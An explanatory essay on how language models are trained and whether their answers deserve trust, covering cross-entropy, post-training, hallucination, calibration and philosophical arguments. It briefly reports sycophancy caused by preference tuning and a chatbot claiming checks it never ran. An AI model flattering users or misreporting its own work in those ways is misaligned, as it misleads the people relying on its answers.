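# How training language models to predict text bears on trust in their answers

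## How language models are trained to produce text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large ones. Developers build these models in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict how text in an enormous collection continues, then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and carry out tasks. The resulting assistant writes fluent prose whether its answer is right or wrong, so a reader cannot judge the answer by how well it reads. A common argument for distrust is that training a program to produce likely text does not train it to produce true text. Whether this argument holds depends on what each stage of training rewards, and on what "confidence" and "trust" mean when the answer comes from a probability model.

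### Tokens, sampling and the training penalty

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest, which therefore splits the same text into more tokens. Tokens don't necessarily match individual letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D/EEP/SEE/K. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the name letter by letter and answered 1.

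Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. This is next-token prediction. It also fixes the probability of any longer passage, because that is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given everything before it:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The software writes an answer one token at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, which developers often adjust to favour the likelier tokens. The program adds the token to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end. The program doesn't go back to erase a bad pick, although later text can correct it.

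Because of random drawing, a model can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, gives a medical example. Given identical instructions to name the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an equally fluent but incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

Training needs no drawing, since the document already contains the next token. The model computes its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Its average over the training text is the cross-entropy loss:

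$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers. With natural logarithms, the loss for each actual next token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-centred models, reports that the loss fell from 2.81 to about 1.74 within some 500 updates after the developers switched to a new mix of training text. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability on the actual next token rose from about 6% to about 18%.

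The formula does not measure whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. A false sentence changes the parameters in the same way as a true one. The formula does reward accurate probabilities in a narrow sense, because the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies of what comes next.

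### From word counts to transformers

Producing fluent-looking text does not require a neural network. Claude Shannon (1948) produced some by hand, using a few books, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. He began with random letters, then gave each letter its frequency in English, then made each letter depend on the one or two before it. For the letter-pair version, he opened a book at random and picked a letter, opened it at another page, read until he met the same letter, and wrote down the letter that followed. He then did the same with whole words. The word-pair sample contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is grammatical but meaningless. Shannon observed that his samples stay coherent over about twice the distance that the statistics cover. He stopped at word pairs because going further would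 have taken an enormous amount of labour.

A few years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon measured how much more context helps by having a person guess text letter by letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. A larger test used a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters, the best possible first guess is right about 18% of the time, which Shannon calculated from frequency tables. With three preceding letters, the guesser was right on the first try 47 times in 100, and with a hundred preceding letters, 80 times. Shannon estimated that the remaining uncertainty is about 2.3 bits per letter when statistics reach back no more than eight letters, and roughly one bit when they reach back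 a hundred. These figures measure the same kind of penalty as the cross-entropy loss, with base-2 logarithms. Distant context therefore improves prediction a great deal, and any system that discards it has a higher loss as a result.

For decades, engineers had little choice but to build models that ignored most of the preceding text. The trigram model, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it, using a table of how often each word followed each pair. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the limit of this method with two unfinished sentences: "She lost it and was completely out of …" and "He lost it and was completely out of …". The first should end in "her mind" and the second in "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her"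 the same probability, $q$, after each. Suppose that these two endings are the only candidates and that the two sentences come up equally often. The model then errs on the "She" sentence with probability $1-q$ and on the "He" sentence with probability $q$, so its average error rate is one half whatever $q$ is. More training text would not help, because the word needed to choose the ending, "She" or "He", is not one of the two words the model uses.

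Extending the window to include "she", which is eight words before the gap, would require a table with a row for every possible run of eight words. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, the table would have $10^{32}$ rows, nearly all of which would stay empty however much text anyone counted.

The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that most current language models use in some form, avoids this problem by not keeping a table. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each list has 6,144 numbers and the stack has 61 layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it. It compares the list at the current position with the list at every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in the earlier information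 in those proportions. A large weight on "She" brings the information that the subject is female to the gap after "out of", where the model makes its prediction, even though seven words lie in between. Training adjusts the parameters that set these weights along with all the others, and it favors weights that find "She" because they lower the loss, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns.

A transformer uses the same parameters for every sentence, so it can handle a run of words that never occurred in its training text, for which a counting model would have no counts. It can also use much earlier text. The K2 Team trained its model first on stretches of 8,192 tokens and later extended the range to 512,000. These abilities make prediction far better, and the text a transformer produces stays coherent over pages, while Shannon's became incoherent after a line. The training objective is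 still to match the model's probabilities to the text.

### From predictor to assistant

This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and a model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. The biggest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, with the same objective. According to the K2 Team, pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing. But a base model is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of an answer.

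Post-training is all the training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by collecting instructions paired with good responses and training the model to reproduce the responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective for supervised fine-tuning as the pretraining objective summed only over the tokens of the response. The model is therefore still trained to predict the next token, but on text the developers chose, and the loss rewards similarity to that text. If the example responses all give definite answers and never admit ignorance, the loss favours definite answers, even to questions where the base model's probabilities were spread over many possible answers.

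Training on human preferences uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. People look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on these choices to score new responses, then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods favour responses that people like. These will often be correct, at least when the people choosing can tell, but they can also be agreeable. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) warns researchers that tuning on human feedback makes models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user, which is a problem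 when a scientist asks for criticism.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's responses, so the scores don't depend on people's preferences. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes, run code that the model wrote. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, the model writes 16 responses to each problem and a checker scores them all. An update then makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. If 4 of the 16 reach the right answer, for example, those 4 become more probable and the other 12 less so. The update also includes a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

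This is the only common training method that rewards correctness directly, so it matters a good deal for the argument that language models have no reason to produce true text. But the score depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, so a right answer reached by luck or through a faulty step scores as high as one reached by sound reasoning. The method also needs a way to check answers, which exists for arithmetic and software but mostly not for a judgement about a contested historical question or a delicate letter to a landlord.

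Developers mix and order these methods differently. They trained OLMo 2 on worked examples, then on preference pairs, then in two rounds with a checker. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following together with admitting ignorance. They then merged the versions and trained the result on more worked examples. In some of the reinforcement learning, the model could use a search engine or run code in a sandbox, and a checker scored the outcome of a whole chain of actions.

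Post-training uses much less text than the training before it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model SmolLM3 saw 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it, or about a third of one percent as many. Token counts understate the computing used in post-training, though, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write all its own attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning alone at 17% of total computing in one full development pipeline, excluding the computing used to generate data beforehand, and predicts that the share will grow. Neither figure measures how much post-training affects a model's answers. A short final stage can change a great deal about which answers a model gives, even if most of what those answers draw on came from earlier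 training.

"It only predicts the next word" is therefore out of date as a description of how developers train today's assistants. It still describes how they produce output, one token at a time, but this matters less than people tend to think. Kalai and colleagues remark in their 2025 preprint that it is statistically no more significant than the fact that a human speaker produces one word at a time. Reinforcement learning does change what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a 70% probability on a token is an estimate of how often text like this continues with that token. After reinforcement learning, it partly reflects a tendency that earned reward, and whether it still works as an estimate has to be tested by experiment.

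### Errors, confidence and trust

Hallucination is the usual word for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Some older work used it for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source document, and writers still use it loosely for almost any mistake. Some hallucinations are arbitrary, like the wrong letter in the sotorasib case, and asking again will often expose them. Others come from a misconception repeated in the training text, and a model may give the same false answer every time.

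Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They wanted the model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy is nearly equal, but when o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with about 46% for the newer model.

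Confidence is a middle ground between a flat answer and a refusal. It may be the probability the model computes for its answer or a number it writes in its reply. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A reliability table sorts answers by confidence to check calibration. The numbers below are invented.

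| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% | 15 points |

This imaginary model is well calibrated at 50% confidence and overconfident at 90%, where one in four answers is wrong instead of one in ten. Weighting each gap by its share of the 1,000 answers gives a calibration error of 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 9 percentage points.

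Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. If the same model attached 67% to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, since 670 of the 1,000 are right, but a user could not tell which answers to check. For that, the model also needs discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that put 98% on every right answer and 97% on every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. A user who noticed the pattern could still sort its answers without a mistake.

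Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, draws mostly on research with people such as pilots and plant operators. It treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their automated navigation too much. It failed, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that might have served them well. With a language model, the corresponding mistakes are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one.

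Lee and See argue that trust should match a system's ability on each function and at each moment, as well as overall. This specificity matters greatly for a chatbot, which takes requests for a proof and for a stranger's birthday through the same text box and answers both in the same even tone. Calibrated trust in a language model has to vary with the model's reliability on the task at hand. A single general opinion of "AI" will probably be too generous for some tasks and too harsh for others.

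Such trust can rest on different kinds of information. Lee and See distinguish a system's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works inside), and its purpose (why someone built it). People often infer one from another, and the inference can fail. "It learned to predict text" describes a model's process but doesn't establish how often its answers are right. Inferring performance from process is also less direct for a model that has gone through later stages of training than for a base model. Which conclusions about trusting a language model's answers follow from how developers train it, and which need evidence about what the finished system does and how people use it?

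## Arguments about what predicting text can teach a model

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that chatbots learn by predicting text. Some argue that such training gives a model no connection to the truth, so its answers deserve no trust of their own. Others argue that people write about a real world, and that no program can predict their writing well without learning much about that world. Both sides infer how well a model performs from how it was trained, and Lee and See warn that this kind of inference can fail. Neither argument can yield an error rate. But one can check the premises of each separately, and finding where those premises fail can help identify which answers to suspect.

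### The argument for distrust

No single author states the argument for distrust in quite this form, but it usually comes down to four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for giving likely text a high probability.
2. Likely text need not be true.
3. Nothing else in the training tracks truth.
4. Therefore, when an answer is true, its truth is incidental.

The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining rewards only likely text, which need not be true. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads to "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star". The model completes all three in the same way, although the first completion states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about a novel, and the third just continues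 a familiar run of words.

Predicting likely text can also produce false answers. An NZ Herald article describes a ChatGPT answer that praised a nonexistent economics paper as a classic. The economist David Smerdon guessed that ChatGPT put the reference together from parts that were each likely given the others. Titles of much-cited economics papers often contain "theory" and "economic", "history" is a natural next word, Douglass North is a much-cited economic historian, and North once wrote a book with Robert Thomas.

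Everything therefore depends on the claim that nothing else in training tracks truth.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument for that claim comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding by Bender and Koller (2020). They distinguish meaning from form, which is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They define it as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve by using those expressions. Understanding consists of getting from the expression to the intent. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argue that no amount of it can teach a model the relation.

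Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a thing, so it sends something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this reply, but all its meaning comes from A's interpretation. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a model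 from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warns that readers find intentions in a language model's output that were never there. The paper describes such a model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. When people talk, each keeps a rough picture of what the other knows and intends, and the paper argues that they do the same by habit when they read any text in their own language. In one of its examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The paper also stresses that a model's text can enter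 a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth.

This matters less for accuracy than it seems to, because meaning in this sense is different from truth. Bender and Koller warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. They also discuss translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. They write that if such programs ever became as accurate as those that learn from pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They respond that accurate translation may not require understanding. If so, a system can be right without understanding, so its lack of understanding doesn't show that its answers are unreliable.

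In the story, the octopus must eventually fail at something new, because people keep forming new intents and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. A system that learns general patterns avoids this problem. Shanahan gives an example with mostly invented words. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the likeliest continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck", even if no one has written that line before. Current assistants also give sensible advice about defending yourself from a bear with sticks. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) still holds that a model of how words are distributed has "nothing like understanding". That may be right on Bender's definition of understanding, but it doesn't help much in predicting which questions a model will get wrong.

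Bender and Koller's argument also covers only language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They imagine one that learns from all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it would be ridiculous to expect this model to execute a program correctly. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Post-training now supplies what the thought experiment left out, because the model writes code, a computer runs it, and the result changes the model's parameters. An assistant trained this way is no longer just a language model by Bender and Koller's definition,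 so their argument doesn't cover it.

### Indifference to truth

Another argument for distrust concerns the speaker's attitude to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the term to ChatGPT. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, or indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which adds an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

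"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues confidently that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, which is speech indifferent to the truth, and more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The soft charge doesn't require ChatGPT to have a mind. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design directs them towards sounding like a person, whether or not what it says is accurate. The paper grants that ChatGPT may be more likely to produce true sentences than false ones if the people who wrote its training text were right more often than chance, but replies that human bullshitters are often right too.

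One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that only an agent can be indifferent to anything, so accusing ChatGPT of bullshitting is a category mistake. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. Someone rehearsing a play doesn't care whether the lines are true either, but we wouldn't usually call that bullshit. Users don't need to settle this dispute, because they care about how often the answers are right, and a label that applies to every answer can't help them decide which ones to check.

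Routledge also argues, more usefully, that a device can track something it doesn't respond to directly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but people use it to find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. Near the poles, magnetic and geographic north can lie in very different directions, so a compass can mislead. The comparison suggests that a model should be least reliable where what people write differs from what is true, or where they have written almost nothing.

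A model can be more accurate than a typical writer on a fact that many people have written about. Suppose that 40% of the texts that date some battle give the right year, and that twelve wrong years appear in 5% of the texts each. Most of the writers are wrong, but the right year is eight times as likely as any other, so a program that always picks the most likely answer gets it right. Shanahan calls this a wisdom-of-the-crowd effect, in which the model learns from the collective output of a huge population and so does not behave like an average member of it. The effect disappears if the writers share a misconception, because if the 60% all gave the same wrong year, the program would give that year every time.

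So the training text provides some contact with the truth, and post-training can add more. A personal blog post, *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, points out in reply to the Glasgow philosophers that developers now reward models directly for correct mathematics and code. The training of current assistants therefore tracks truth in at least one way besides text prediction.

The argument for distrust still supports a weaker conclusion. "Incidental" can mean that nobody aimed at the truth or that the truth is a matter of luck, and the argument works only if the two go together. They often do on questions that few people have written about and no checker covers, but not on arithmetic or on who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

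### Prediction as compression

According to the argument for trust, the people who wrote the training text were mostly writing about something, such as a battle, a recipe or a fault in a program, and the facts influenced which words they chose. A model that represents those facts will therefore predict the words better than one that doesn't. Since training improves the model's predictions, it should lead the model to represent the facts, and the model can then answer questions about them.

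Predicting text could teach a model to add, for example. Suppose the training text contains many sums whose answers are two-digit numbers, all equally common. A model that has learned only to expect a two-digit number gives each of the 90 candidates a probability of 1/90, so its average loss on the answers is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. A model that can add has a loss close to zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the loss, even though nobody set out to reward addition.

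*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea more exact. Compressing a file here means storing it in fewer bits while keeping it exactly recoverable. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities. In the paper's example, the text is "AIXI". The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the range from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. It repeats this for the remaining letters. Someone with the same model can recover the whole text from any number in the final range, and specifying such a number takes fewer digits when the range is wider.

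Better predictions allow a shorter code. A symbol with predicted probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for one in a thousand. The average number of bits per symbol is the cross-entropy loss with base-2 logarithms. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same task as training it to compress text, and a good compressor has to use as many regularities in the text as it can, including those that come from facts about the world.

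Delétang and colleagues tested this on one-gigabyte files of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard program | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2, a stronger standard program | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
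| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia text, more than doubled the size of images and speech when used to compress them. Chinchilla was also trained mainly on text, but it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. Predicting text on a large scale evidently produces some general ability to find patterns in unfamiliar data.

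It is harder to tell from the total how much of this compression comes from knowledge of the world. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have memorised some of the text. The model also occupies 140 gigabytes, and including it makes the "compressed" file about 140 times as large as the original. Most importantly, a lot of compression requires no knowledge of the world. gzip removes two thirds of the Wikipedia file mainly by finding repeated strings, and a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, far too few to hold much of an encyclopedia, removes 83%. Knowledge of facts probably accounts for some of the further compression Chinchilla achieves.

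### Where low loss fails to bring truth

The loss is an average over everything in the training text, so a rare fact barely affects it. A birthday might appear only once in the 15.1 trillion tokens on which the K2 Team first trained its largest model. A model with no idea of the date spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, so its loss on the date is $\ln 365$, or about 5.9. Learning the date would lower the average loss by 5.9 divided by 15.1 trillion, or about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. If a grammatical choice comes up once in every thousand tokens, raising the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average by about $6 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 1.5 billion times as much. A model can therefore predict text very well without learning the birthday, so a low average loss doesn't assure someone who asks for the date that the answer is right.

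A model that predicts people's writing well must also predict their mistakes. Suppose that 70% of the texts that complete some sentence give the truth and 30% repeat a myth. A model that assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, while a model that puts 99% on the truth and 1% on the myth has a loss of 1.39. Pretraining reduces this loss, so it pushes the model to match what people write, even where they are wrong. A good predictor also uses hints in the earlier text, and if the page reads like a conspiracy forum, the myth becomes the better prediction. Such a model may represent both the fact and the kind of person who gets it wrong, and post-training then has to get the model to state the fact. Removing false statements from the training text wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting a model to text produces errors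 even if every statement in the text is true.

Different inner workings can also produce the same predictions. Suppose a speaker says "It is raining" with probability 0.8 and "It was dry" with probability 0.2. After "It", the next word is then "is" with probability 0.8 and "was" with probability 0.2. A speaker who chooses the whole sentence in advance will produce the same sentences, equally often, as one who draws each word from those probabilities. Word-by-word output therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a plan or facts behind its words, and correct probabilities don't show that it has them. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time, but they acknowledge that their comparison is purely statistical and ignores computation.

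For a user, the difference appears on unusual questions. A model that has learned to add and a model that has memorized every sum in its training text have the same loss on that text, but only the first can handle a new sum. Similarly, Bender and Koller recount that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments until Niven and Kao (2019) added versions of the questions with one part negated. Its score then fell to chance because it had relied on telltale words. Finding out which kind of model one has requires testing it on unusual cases or looking inside the network, as in experiments on whether models build internal maps of the world.

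### Objective, mechanism and product

"It just predicts the next word" can refer to three things, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. The first is the objective, which is what training rewards. The second is the mechanism, which is how the trained network computes its probabilities. The third is the behaviour of the finished product, a chatbot with post-training, hidden instructions and often a search engine or a way to run code.

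Calling a language model a text predictor describes its pretraining correctly but leaves out the rest of its training. The description explains almost nothing about how the model works, because it names the output and not the method, and it gives no indication of how often the finished product's answers are right. We also can't safely draw conclusions about the training objective, the mechanism or the product from one another. A product whose network can't multiply will still give correct answers if the software around the network passes the problem to a calculator. A network that encodes the right date can still give a wrong one, because the program selecting its output drew an unlikely token or because raters preferred answers that agreed with the user during training.

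Proofs illustrate the difference between trusting a mechanism and trusting its product. Shanahan observes that people trust a theorem prover because its computational steps mirror valid steps of logic. To trust a model's own reasoning in the same way, one would have to examine the network and find a mechanism that does the same. This is unnecessary if a separate program checks the finished proof, so mathematicians can accept a checked proof from a model whose workings nobody understands.

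Shanahan similarly distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. On this view, the bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because it only predicts sequences and has no access to a reality against which to check them. Fine-tuning on human preferences changes little, because the model still produces likely words, only now ones that raters would approve of. This describes training on preferences fairly, but it fits training with a checker less well, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what a rater thinks. Shanahan also imagines an astronomical number of raters who train a model from scratch, starting with random tokens and approving whatever looks a little more like language. Given enough time, they would produce something comparable to a model that learned by prediction. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process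 behind it, which weakens both the argument for distrust and the argument for trust.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects a common reading of the 2022 paper, that chatbots are mere predictors and so cannot have beliefs. For Shanahan, the question was always when the word "belief" fits without caveats, and the answer depends on what a system can do. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot across the room is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats when a system has a camera, web search, a robot body or the ability to run code. Being able to check also helps with reliability, though that is a separate matter from belief, since a system can misread a web page. A system that has run some code has better grounds for reporting that the code works than one that has only written it.

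A chatbot may report a check that never took place. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends thinking of a chatbot's conversation as role-play, an idea it takes from Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, a chatbot may write "I have double-checked this" only because the line suits the role of a careful assistant. The statement is evidence that the answer is correct only if the system did run a check.

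Fluent prose can mislead in the same way. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) separates formal linguistic competence, a command of the rules and patterns of language, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. The distinction is based on evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on these debates, explains that some people with aphasia, a language disorder, have limited grammar but can still solve logic puzzles and compose music. Mahowald and colleagues found that models had surprisingly good formal competence but "spotty" functional competence, which often required special fine-tuning or external modules. Developers have since added both on a large scale, which makes that assessment out of date.

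*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) criticises the distinction, arguing that separate brain mechanisms would not show that language and thought develop separately in a person. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two are separate inside a language model. The practical warning against treating fluency as a sign of knowledge applies whatever the answer to either question. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that readers assume a mind behind any fluent reply because, for most of history, only people produced open-ended, meaningful language. A person's clear, well-organised explanation of an obscure tax rule is some evidence that they have studied it. The same explanation from a model is much weaker evidence of knowledge, because pretraining rewards fluency on nearly every token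 and knowledge of the tax rule on very few.

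## Mathematical results on calibration

Fluent wording is weak evidence that an answer is right, but the probabilities a model assigns to that wording may be better evidence if they are calibrated. Training with cross-entropy loss encourages calibration in base models, even though developers don't train them with calibration in mind. Several theorems describe how strong this effect is and when it fails.

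### Why cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities

Suppose that 70% of the documents containing some half-finished sentence continue it one way and 30% continue it another way. If a model gives the first continuation a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

If 70% of documents continue one way and 30% another, giving the first continuation a probability of 0.7 produces an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss on the 70% from 0.357 to 0.105 but increases it on the other 30% from 1.204 to 2.303, so the average rises to 0.765. Lowering the probability to 0.5 also raises the average, to 0.693. For a predicted probability $q$, the slope of the average loss is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is lowest. The same calculation shows that for any other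 split, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual proportion.

Statisticians call a penalty "proper" if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the probability that the model did not assign to the actual continuation. If there are two possible continuations and one has a true probability of 0.7, predicting 0.7 for it gives an average penalty of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. Training with this penalty would therefore reward false certainty.

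The cross-entropy loss always splits into two parts, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls irreducible and reducible. The irreducible part comes from real variety in the text. The reducible part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In this example, where the true probability is 0.7, the irreducible part is 0.611. The reducible part is zero for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.154 for a prediction of 0.9.

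A calibrated model may assign a probability of 0.7 for either of two reasons. The training documents may disagree, or they may agree on each fact but the model has learned these facts so poorly that it can't do better than 70% on them. More training can fix the poor learning but not the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme example of a predictor that is fully calibrated even though it ignores the preceding text and always reports how common each token is overall.

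### Agreement with text and agreement with truth

If 70% of documents repeat a myth, the ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7. That probability is perfectly calibrated against the text, even though the myth is false.

Suppose the documents split 70 to 30 on each of 100 questions, so the model has 70% confidence in each majority answer. If the majority is right on 70 of the questions, the model's confidence also matches the truth. If the majority is right on 95, the model is underconfident. If someone picked the questions because most people get them wrong, the majority may be right on none, and the model is then overconfident. The loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the text, so the guarantee that confidence matches the text extends to the truth only to the extent that the text is true.

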